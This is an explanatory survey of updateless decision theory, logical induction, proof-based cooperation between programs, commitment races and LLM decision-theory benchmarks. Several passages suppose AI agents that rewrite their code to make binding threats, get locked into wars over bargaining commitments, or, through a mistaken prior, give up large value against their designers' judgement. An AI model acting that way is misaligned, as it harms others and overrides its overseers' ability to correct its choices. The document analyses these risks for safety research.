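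Deciding how far back the agent should go is also difficult. If Omega used the first digit of pi, the agent would have to consult beliefs it held before it knew that digit. An agent that goes back far enough will reach a time when it hadn't worked out whether 2 + 2 = 4. UDT needs a starting point at which the agent hasn't yet learned the digit but already has sensible beliefs about mathematics.

### Logical induction

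In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four coauthors proposed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. It works like a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the probability the system assigns to the sentence. Every day the system sets new prices, and a separate program that searches for proofs adds to a list of proved theorems.

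The traders are computer programs. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings are not. A system of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose that every day the market takes a new digit of pi and prices "this digit is even" and "this digit is odd" at 45 cents each. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1. The trader makes a sure profit of 10 cents a day, which adds up without limit. A logical inductor may misprice the digits this way for a while, but it can't do so forever.

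Logical induction relaxes the usual test of rational beliefs, which is that no bookmaker can trap the agent in a Dutch book. Demski and coauthors point out that this test assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent. When the uncertainty is about calculations, it isn't clear what "knows as much" means, because some conclusions are harder to reach than others. Logical induction therefore rules out only the losses that an opponent could find easily.

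Garrabrant and his coauthors proved that a computer can, in principle, produce such prices. Their algorithm goes through the possible traders, caps how much each can lose, and each day looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit, however the sentences turn out. It is far too slow to use. They also proved that any logical inductor has these properties:

- The price of each sentence settles down to a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability. The price of every provable sentence approaches $1.
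- If an efficient program can list a series of provable sentences, the market learns to price them near $1 as fast as the program can list them, even if the proofs take much longer to find.
- If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is even" approaches 50 cents for later and later digits.
- The system develops accurate beliefs about its own prices.

This is close to what Dai's module needed, but all these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the prices for the first thousand days with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a thousand days. Demski and coauthors write that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything".

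An agent that updates can tolerate wrong early beliefs about mathematics because it acts on its latest beliefs, but a UDT agent acts on its earliest ones. Suppose that on its first day a UDT agent gives a probability of 90% to 3 × 7 = 22. Years later, Omega asks it for $100 and explains that it would have given the agent $200 if 3 × 7 were 22, provided that the agent would pay in the present case. By the first day's beliefs, a policy of paying is worth 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $100 = $170, so the agent pays, although it now knows that 3 × 7 = 21. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues more generally that an agent that keeps acting on its old mathematical beliefs may follow a stupid strategy forever because those beliefs were wrong.

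Designers could let the system run for a while before fixing its prior. But the longer it runs, the more digits of pi it works out, and the fewer of Omega's deals it will accept. The theory of logical induction doesn't determine the right time to stop.

### Proposals from 2025

Soto and Demski had already built a version of UDT on logical induction in 2023. *Understanding Trust* says that this version was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem, then sketches some ideas for a better version.

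The aim is an agent that acts as if it had updated on its calculations unless it has a good reason not to. UDT already treats ordinary observations this way, as in the biased-coin version of counterfactual mugging. If the same held for calculations, a terrible prior would do much less harm. The agent would drop its old opinion of 3 × 7 for nearly every purpose, but it would still pay in the deal above, where Omega makes the payoff depend on the agent's policy. Demski and coauthors don't know how to get this result, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as an "observation" when an agent learns something by thinking.

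A UDT agent's policy normally maps observations to actions, but an agent may change its mind after an hour of thought without observing anything. One proposal is to redefine a policy so that it maps every complete list of beliefs the agent might have to an action.

UDT has to average over everything the agent might observe, so the agent needs a probability for each list of beliefs it might hold tomorrow. A logical inductor doesn't provide these probabilities. On any given day, it has priced only a finite number of sentences, and a sentence that states all of those prices is much longer than any sentence it has priced.

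Sam Eisenstat's answer, in unpublished work that Demski and coauthors describe, is Bayesian logical induction. It divides sentences into "small" ones, which the market actually prices, and "large" ones, which it doesn't. One can assign the large sentences any prices without giving an efficient trader a way to exploit the market. Eisenstat uses this freedom to make each day's change of prices equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian update on the sentence "tomorrow's price list is Q". The prices have to satisfy this equation:

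P(φ today) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) × (price of φ in Q)

Here φ is any small sentence, and the sum runs over all the price lists the agent might have tomorrow, rounded so that there are finitely many. If φ costs 60 cents today, the agent might think it equally likely to cost 80 or 40 cents tomorrow, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the price turns out to be 80 cents, that counts as an observation that UDT can use.

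Demski and coauthors argue that the new system is still a logical inductor because it agrees with the original one on small sentences, but they leave out some details about the rounding. They also point out that an agent can satisfy the equation by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Such an agent would assign zero probability to any change in prices, which would make its beliefs unsuitable for planning with UDT. The equation is therefore too permissive and needs a further condition.

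They suggest two candidates. One is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B, even for large sentences. The other, which Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes something about every number should believe it about each particular number, however long the sentence that describes that number. Both would help the agent apply what it knows about the results of its actions to conditions such as "if my beliefs were Q, I would do a", which are always large.

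Demski and coauthors conjecture that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work under computational uncertainty (their preferred name for logical uncertainty) and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. The tiling theorems they have proved assume a prior and don't specify how an agent with limited computing power would get one.

### The price of not updating

Soto, who worked on this problem with Demski, came to doubt that it has a general solution. An agent that might one day play Omega's game has a reason not to let its choices depend on the digit of pi. It also has many reasons to learn the digit, or the mathematics behind it, because knowledge helps it in situations it can't foresee. The same conflict arises for every piece of information. The agent can use the information to respond better to its situation, or commit to not using it and gain from others who predict its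 behaviour, but Soto argues that it can't do both with the same information in the same decision.

Yudkowsky objected, in the comments under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of learning. He wrote that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted. It can calculate the digit and still pay Omega, whereas information can harm an updating agent.

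Soto agreed, and restated the problem as choosing which actions should depend on which information. This choice is easy if an agent can list the situations it will face. Suppose it knows that it will meet either Omega or a quiz-show host who offers $1,000 for the correct parity of the digit. It can adopt a policy of calculating the digit for the host and paying Omega regardless of the digit, and it loses nothing in either case. But a real agent can't list every situation. It has to use whatever prior it has to decide in advance how far to trust what it will later discover, and a bad prior will lead it to decide badly. Other agents make this harder, since each may want to commit before it learns what the rest will do.

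Another commenter thought that an agent should be able to learn everything first and then ignore whatever it would be better off not using. Soto replied that deciding what to ignore raises the same problem. If the agent uses all its information to decide, its choice still depends on that information, and a predictor can exploit this. If it doesn't, it is following a rule set in advance, which is what an updateless agent does anyway.

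### Updating on calculations only

Some commenters think an agent should act on its latest mathematical knowledge but remain updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss but refuse after working out the digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still handle the more realistic Newcomblike problems. One commenter accepted that the agent would do badly in a world full of muggings based on mathematics, but saw no reason to expect such a world. If it did arise, the agent could bind itself in advance, as a CDT agent would before Newcomb's problem.

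Soto had three objections. First, the agent would have to bind itself before it had thought much, so it might choose its commitments badly. Second, other agents might keep the advantages of ignoring mathematical facts and exploit an agent that gave them up. Third, philosophers since W. V. O. Quine have doubted that a sharp line separates truths of logic from truths about the world. The commenter answered that designers don't need to settle whether such a line exists, because they can define a channel through which observations arrive and count everything the agent does internally as calculation.

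That definition is clear enough to implement, but it can give odd results. An agent that works out the digit in its own circuits has done a calculation, so it refuses to pay. If it reads the same digit off a pocket calculator, it has made an observation, so it pays. The agent knows the same fact in both cases but acts differently depending on where the arithmetic took place. This matters little if muggings of this kind are rare. The approach also prevents the worst failure, since an agent that always acts on its latest mathematics won't pay anyone over 3 × 7 = 22. A commenter on Demski's essay who held a similar view had a formal criterion meant to capture it, but hadn't yet shown that it makes an agent learn in the way Demski wanted.

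### Learning after a delay

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* draws the line elsewhere. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, or the same digit of pi. If the result had been different, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. A UDT agent pays forever, because by its prior the bargain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would begin to feel foolish if they kept paying.

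Several readers found the example unpersuasive. One compared it to a single mugging paid in instalments, and Demski later conceded that it persuades only people who already share the intuition.

Demski describes a possible remedy, a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT, but it uses a prior that includes everything it had learned up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. If the delay is a year, the agent pays Omega $100 a week for about 52 weeks and then stops. It will still pay on a new coin, because it hasn't yet updated on the result.

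The obvious objection is that an agent like this would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. Demski replied that a UDT agent with a broad and ignorant prior would probably want to rewrite itself too. The 2025 tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 weakens this reply. But the theorem holds however bad the prior is, so it doesn't show that designers should want a UDT 1.1 agent.

### Paying for worlds that designers don't believe in

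A bad prior can also be dangerous outside mathematics. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to act as an updating agent would. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even after it has seen that it is on Earth. This has the same structure as the No-mega case, but Demski uses it to argue more broadly that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and that a broad prior will contain a great many Lizard Worlds.

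A commenter asked whether this problem is peculiar to UDT, since an ordinary agent might also begin with a strong belief that God will punish it after death for eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that this is a problem but thought UDT has it worse. An updating agent drops Lizard World as soon as it sees that it is somewhere else, which leaves only the hypotheses about its own world that it can't test. A UDT agent has to deal with those hypotheses and with worlds like Lizard World.

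This can misalign a Friendly AI through its prior, even if its goals are correct. Suppose designers give a UDT agent the right utility function, but its prior assigns a 10% probability to a world W that they consider a one-in-a-million possibility. A powerful being in W predicts what the agent would do in our world, and will create $20 million worth of benefits in W if the agent would give up $1 million worth here. By the agent's prior, the deal gains 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million and costs 0.9 × $1 million = $900,000, so the agent accepts. By the designers' beliefs, the deal gains $20 and costs almost $1 million. The agent will accept every deal of this kind, however much evidence it sees that it is in our world.

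Differences in priors between updating agents usually matter less over time, because shared evidence tends to bring their beliefs together. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* observes that updateless agents lack this protection. A UDT agent and its designers could agree about every fact and value and still disagree permanently about what the agent should do.

The money may not be wasted if all mathematical structures exist, as Dai thought possible, because W may then be as real as our own world, and an agent that helps people there does some good. *Existing UDTs* rejects this argument because it finds no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete the others in it. Even someone who accepts the multiverse has to decide how much weight to give each world, and the agent's weights could be wrong.

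Demski considered giving the agent its designers' own prior, but pointed out that people don't know exactly what their prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is right. If the AI is updateless about this question, it will compromise between the two, and the compromise might be catastrophic by the standard of the correct one. So the designers will want it to update on at least this question. A critic replied that facts about which prior people endorse are also facts about the world, and that some other agent might punish the AI for updating on them too. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory works reasonably well if it does.

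Designers could also let an AI learn about the world before it makes any commitments. *Existing UDTs* favours an EDT agent that chooses policies for the future using everything it currently knows. Such an agent would do well in any Newcomblike problem it foresaw, and it wouldn't make sacrifices for the sake of worlds it had already ruled out. But if it could rewrite itself as soon as it was switched on, it might lock in its first, ignorant beliefs and end up with many of UDT's faults. The designers would have to withhold that ability until the agent had learned enough, or find a prior that made nearly all early commitments unattractive to it.

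They would also lose the tiling property that made UDT attractive for a safety proof. An EDT agent will want to replace its decision procedure once it can, possibly through a series of increasingly obscure changes. *Existing UDTs* conjectures that people could still understand the result well enough to analyse how it behaves on the problems that matter most, but nobody has yet shown this.

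## How would such an agent deal with other agents?

In most of the cases so far, the predictor or blackmailer follows a fixed rule and only the agent has a decision to make. When two agents can predict each other, each one's best choice depends on what the other will do, and neither can treat the other's choice as settled. Work on this problem has had one clear success, showing that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without risking cooperation with a defector.

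### Cooperation by proof

A program could cooperate safely by comparing its opponent's code with its own and defecting unless they were identical. J. V. Howard described such a program in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz later pointed out that two copies of it form a "program equilibrium", in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which adding a comment to one program's code makes the other program defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the code runs. A program could run its opponent's code instead, but if both did this, neither would finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it.

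*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code, but Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate. His proof works even if different people wrote the two programs. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

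1. If PA proves A, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates. So if A is provable, B is true. Similarly, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it also proves A and B separately.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, which uses only the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".
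5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and get 2 points each.

Löb's theorem, which makes one agent turn down $10 and stops another from trusting its successor, also shows that two programs will both cooperate if each cooperates only when it can prove that the other will. The result depends on which action requires a proof. If each program cooperated by default and defected only when it could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

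No opponent can exploit FairBot if everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, a player who replaces one with a defector therefore gets 1 point instead of 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a study of learning agents that respond to one another's programs, uses this argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

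FairBots can cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot with limited time, which checks every proof up to some length, will also cooperate with itself if the length limit is high enough.

FairBot has one fault, which is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues defend taking the extra point with a story about a cold. You could say that a cold virus "cooperates" with you by not mutating into something that would put you in hospital, but you wouldn't repay it by going out and infecting your friends. Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

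- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to recognise a FairBot. A FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof in PA that the defector will cooperate. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA can't, because it can't rule out that it is inconsistent and therefore proves everything.

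With the usual payoffs, the programs score as follows:

| | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that cooperates only with exact copies | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others here, but no program is best against every opponent. Someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector. It therefore defects against PrudentBot, which doesn't cooperate with constant defectors. They don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they couldn't use that expectation to define the best program.

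They also ask whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet", because their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long computations. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates how much the exchange matters with two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play a Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If both people would defect in that position themselves, they have reason to make their AIs defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless design.

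### When the better predictor loses

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious compromise. Other games have many possible compromises, and each player prefers a different one. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot only turn such a game into a bargaining problem, without indicating how to solve it.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss an example that Slepnev published in 2011. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, so they write 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent then looks for the best outcome it can prove. Any number above 1 would leave it with nothing,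 so it writes 1.

The better predictor does worse, which is troubling because Yudkowsky designed TDT around the idea that extra knowledge or computing power should never harm a rational agent. Here the agent might have done better if it couldn't simulate the human.

The game may also show a failure of reflective consistency, depending on why the human writes 9. If they would write 9 against anyone, the agent can get at most $1 and gains nothing by rewriting itself. But if they write 9 because they correctly believe that UDT agents give in, an agent that could visibly commit to refusing less than $5 would do better, so a UDT agent would want to make that commitment. UDT chooses whole policies, so it could in principle recommend refusing from the start. However, the agent would have to recognise that its own policy affects what people believe about UDT agents, and nobody knows how to construct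 the kind of logical counterfactual this requires.

Dai's 2009 game, in which a CDT entry earns 6 against Omega's two TDT programs and a TDT entry only 5, raises a similar problem for TDT. The CDT entry earns more because it defects while Omega's programs cooperate. If q is the chance that their opponent is the other TDT program, cooperating is worth 5q to them, and defecting is worth 1 because the other TDT program would defect too. They therefore cooperate whenever q is above one fifth, even if most of their possible opponents are defectors.

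A TDT agent playing in person would gain by becoming a defector, so TDT isn't reflectively consistent in this game. Yudkowsky replied under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that his claim of consistency didn't cover games of this kind.

Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if Omega's programs refused to cooperate whenever the contestant submitted a CDT program. The CDT entry would then earn 1 instead of 6, so the contestant would submit a TDT program and earn 5. But carrying out the threat would leave each of Omega's programs with 1 instead of an expected 2.5. The threat works only if the contestant takes it into account before choosing, and the contestant could just as well try to commit to CDT first and leave Omega's programs to choose their best response.

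### Who decides first?

Agents can predict choices that nobody has made yet, so the order of events doesn't settle which agent must adapt to the other. Dai suggested that a logical order might settle it instead. If only one of two agents can simulate the other, the simulated agent in effect decides first, and the simulator has to take that decision as given. This would explain why the human wins Slepnev's game, and it would also give agents a reason to compete at being less intelligent.

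Whether deciding first is an advantage depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who can predict the other's move wins, so deciding second is better. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Yudkowsky argued that since both players in a game like Chicken want to decide first, the solution can't be a fixed order, but he had no alternative.

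The difficulty disappears when all players share a utility function. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a LessWrong post, argues that everyone using UDT is then an equilibrium and gives them the best result available. If everyone in Dai's game wanted to maximise the total score, a TDT entry would produce 5 + 5 = 10 and a CDT entry only 6 + 0 = 6, so nobody would submit CDT. The post's author leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma to a theory of bargaining and doubts that anyone will ever reduce game theory to decision theory. Proof-based cooperation had produced, in the author's words, a "zoo of solutions", with no clear winner.

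This limits how useful UDT can be to a Friendly AI. The theory might help copies of the AI cooperate, but it wouldn't settle how the AI should bargain with a machine that has different goals.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, are bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Each can gain by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. "Before" here refers to the order in which an agent learns and decides things, not to clock time.

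The agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing themselves, but each has a reason to stop thinking early, so it may bind itself while it still understands very little. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't commit herself to carrying out the threat, but an AI that can edit its own code might be able to make such a threat binding.

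In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other sets the limit by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into a war.

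These two standards of fairness can differ a lot. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy and get nothing if they can't agree. The first can use all 100 units, but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so each gets two thirds of what it could use. If each AI adopts the standard that favours it, together they demand about 117 units, and each sincerely believes the other is asking for more than is fair.

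Updateless agents are especially prone to this, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Suppose an agent in Slepnev's game can either be stubborn and always write 9, or be flexible and write 5 but settle for 1 against an opponent committed to 9. Let r be the probability, by the agent's prior, that its opponent will read its policy and accommodate it, writing 1 if the agent is stubborn and 5 if it is flexible. Otherwise the opponent is committed to 9. The stubborn policy is worth 9r and the flexible one 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r, so stubbornness is better whenever r is above 20%. Two agents with such priors will both write 9 and get nothing, even if each sees that the other is committed, because each acts on its prior. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* makes the related complaint that UDT is "going in blind" and so has little ability to tell which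 equilibrium it is in.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human societies, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why AIs might be worse. They could make credible commitments by changing their code, their threats could be more devastating, and a powerful AI might care less about its reputation. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome, but he worries that even an AI with good values could end up in so many fights that its makers would wish they had built something else.

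### Ways to avoid a race

Yudkowsky thinks that races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who claims to be committed. He proposes accepting unfair demands only often enough that the other player expects slightly less from them than from a fair split. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand is worth slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. Against a demand for $9, the acceptance probability would be slightly below 5/9. In Slepnev's game, a human facing an agent known to follow this rule would have no reason to write 9 instead of 5.

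When the other player demands $6, the rule accepts five times out of six and earns about $3.33 on average, whereas always accepting would earn $4. Giving up the difference makes sense if it deters such demands, but it won't deter an opponent who is already committed. The opponent might also follow a rule that punishes anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own. The method then needs some agreement about fairness, which was lacking in Kokotajlo's example, though occasional failed deals are still much better than war.

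Dai replied that he couldn't see how to generalise Yudkowsky's answer into a decision theory, even informally, and that he had made little progress on the problem since 2009. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't solve. He was describing properties he thought a solution should have, not deriving them from first principles.

Other proposals try to make commitments less dangerous. An agent can refuse to look at what others have committed to, like a driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold. Throwing out your steering wheel won't make the other driver swerve if they can't see you do it, so there is no reason to try it if you know about the blindfold. But two blindfolded drivers can still crash. Agents could also agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, during which each can withdraw in response to the others. That gives them time to notice a clash,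 but they may race to influence what happens at the end of the delay.

A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to the rules of an interaction that leaves no party worse off, regardless of how they would have bargained without it. For instance, two AIs might agree to walk away instead of fighting if their demands clash. The difficulty is that making conflict less harmful could encourage either side to demand more.

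Kokotajlo favours having an AI put off detailed thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has a better theory of bargaining. He is fairly optimistic that capable AIs would manage at least as well as human societies do, but he isn't confident of it, so he still treats the problem as a priority. His suggestion also relies on the AI's judgement about when it has learned enough, and the decision theory doesn't supply that judgement.

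### Can an agent derive that it should refuse blackmail?

Proof-based UDT refuses to pay in retro blackmail. Its proof that refusing is better relies on the blackmailing researcher releasing the virus only after predicting that the AI will pay. If the researcher would release it regardless, refusing would cost the AI $150 million and paying only $100 million. The same algorithm would then prove that paying is better, and pay.

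An agent may not know which kind of blackmailer it will meet. Let p be the agent's prior probability that the blackmailer will release the virus whatever the agent's policy is. If the agent's policy is to pay, it loses $100 million either way, whereas if its policy is to refuse, it loses $150 million with probability p and otherwise nothing. Refusing is therefore better only if p is below two thirds.

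The value of p depends on what victims do. A stubborn blackmailer gains $100 million from each victim who pays and loses $150 million on each who refuses, so stubbornness is profitable only if more than 60% pay. If nearly everyone refuses, blackmailers have no reason to be stubborn, and refusing is right. Stubborn blackmailers rarely lose money if nearly everyone pays, and once most blackmailers are stubborn, paying is right. Either situation can persist, and expected utility alone doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

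Yudkowsky wants an agent to ignore threats but respond to offers, so that others have an incentive to make offers but not threats. The agent therefore has to tell the two apart. Under a test Parfit proposed in 1984, "I'll do X unless you do Y" is a threat if X would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the listener. Parfit also thought it could be rational to turn oneself into someone who ignores threats. But in his example, such a person refuses to hand over a coconut to someone who always carries out threats, and both die in the explosion that follows. Parfit concluded that refusing was still irrational, even though acquiring the disposition had been rational.

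Timeless and updateless decision theory support refusing a blackmailer who responds to the agent's policy. Designers would have to justify separately the further assumption that the agent should refuse every threat, including those from agents that have already committed themselves.

### Agents that model each other

Recent formal work addresses the more basic question of how agents can predict each other at all. Standard results about learning in games assume that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the player gives some probability to the game it is actually in. This is hard to arrange when the players are all modelling each other. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, a 2016 result by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved this long-standing problem. The three researchers used reflective oracles to break the regress of players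 modelling each other's models.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., November 2025) extends this approach to agents that also predict their own actions. Unlike FairBot, these agents don't need to read each other's code. Each treats its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two AIs might be similar because they were built from the same model or because they separately learned the same way of doing a task.

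Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. The proof assumes that those beliefs contain a grain of truth. In an "embedded equilibrium", each agent instead does the best it can given how similar the agents really are. The classical Nash equilibrium does not account for similarity, so it rules out cooperation even between exact copies in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

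This gives a much better account of mutual prediction than UDT had in 2009, but it doesn't solve the bargaining problem. Suppose two such agents play Slepnev's game repeatedly. One expects the other to write 9 no matter what, so it writes 1. The other expects a 1, so it writes 9. Each does the best it can given its beliefs, and every round goes as it expected. The theorem allows them to settle into this pattern as well as on 5 each.

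## Do trained AI systems decide in any of these ways?

Developers build present-day AI systems by training a neural network, adjusting its many numerical parameters until the network performs well. Whatever method the network has for making choices comes from that training, not from a decision rule that someone wrote. Researchers have to analyse the training or run experiments to find out how a trained system chooses when others copy or predict it.

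### What reward teaches a predictable learner

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that have brought the highest rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what such a program learns when its surroundings respond to its policy as well as to its actions (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, 2021). One of their examples is a self-driving car. If it drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which, careful driving looks well worth the extra time. But once everyone knows that cars of this type are always careful, other drivers cut in front of them, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

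They call this kind of setting a Newcomblike decision process. It has a set of states, s, a set of actions, a, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Two functions complete the definition:

- T(s, a, π) gives the next state, possibly with some randomness.
- R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a.

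In an ordinary decision process, neither function depends on π.

Bell and colleagues study "value-based" learners, which estimate the reward to expect from each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates are then accurate, the final policy must be "strongly ratifiable" in every state the learner keeps visiting. That is, every action the policy ever takes in those states is among the best available, given that the policy stays the same.

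Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. Let p be the probability that the learner takes one box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with that probability. The expected rewards are:

- One box: 10p
- Both boxes: 10p + 5
- The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But at any p, taking both earns 5 more than taking one, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both every time. The learner ends up choosing as a CDT agent would, although nobody programmed it to follow CDT.

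This depends on the predictor knowing only the probabilities. If it forecasts the actual choice with a fixed accuracy, the learner earns more when it one-boxes, so it learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at random while someone with its source code knows the odds. The result also depends on what the learner scores. If it scored whole policies, it would give 10 to one-boxing and 5 to two-boxing, and would choose one box.

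Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts you will be in. The best policy is to pick a city by a fair coin toss. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities.

"Softmax" learners choose better-looking actions more often and gradually become less random. In an experiment on an altered version of the problem, meeting Death in Aleppo was worth 5, which made it best to go there two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found that policy if their randomness fell slowly enough. But in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who used the learner's own probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, neither kind of learner appeared to settle. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither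 ever would, but they haven't proved it.

### Knowing the theories and agreeing with them

Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn first from a large amount of human writing, including arguments about Newcomb's problem. A model may therefore be able to describe what each decision theory recommends without following any of them.

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions that test a model's capability and attitudes separately. The current version, DTBench, has 537 handwritten questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers that don't depend on which theory the model prefers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions.

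In the 2024 study, models that did better on the capability questions and on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box, as the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts. The capability questions have since become too easy to separate the best models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right.

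Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 again found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). "EDT" is a loose label here, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly every question in the set, as members of the team behind the questions explained in the comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report. The few exceptions include counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory 100 times out of 100, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*.

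The trend might come from better reasoning or from training on text by people who favour these theories. An informal test in early 2026 gives some reason to doubt that the models were applying a rule. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that all seven leading models tested took one box in Newcomb's problem, and that the six that also answered the smoking-lesion problem all chose to smoke. FDT recommends this combination, and so does EDT on some readings.

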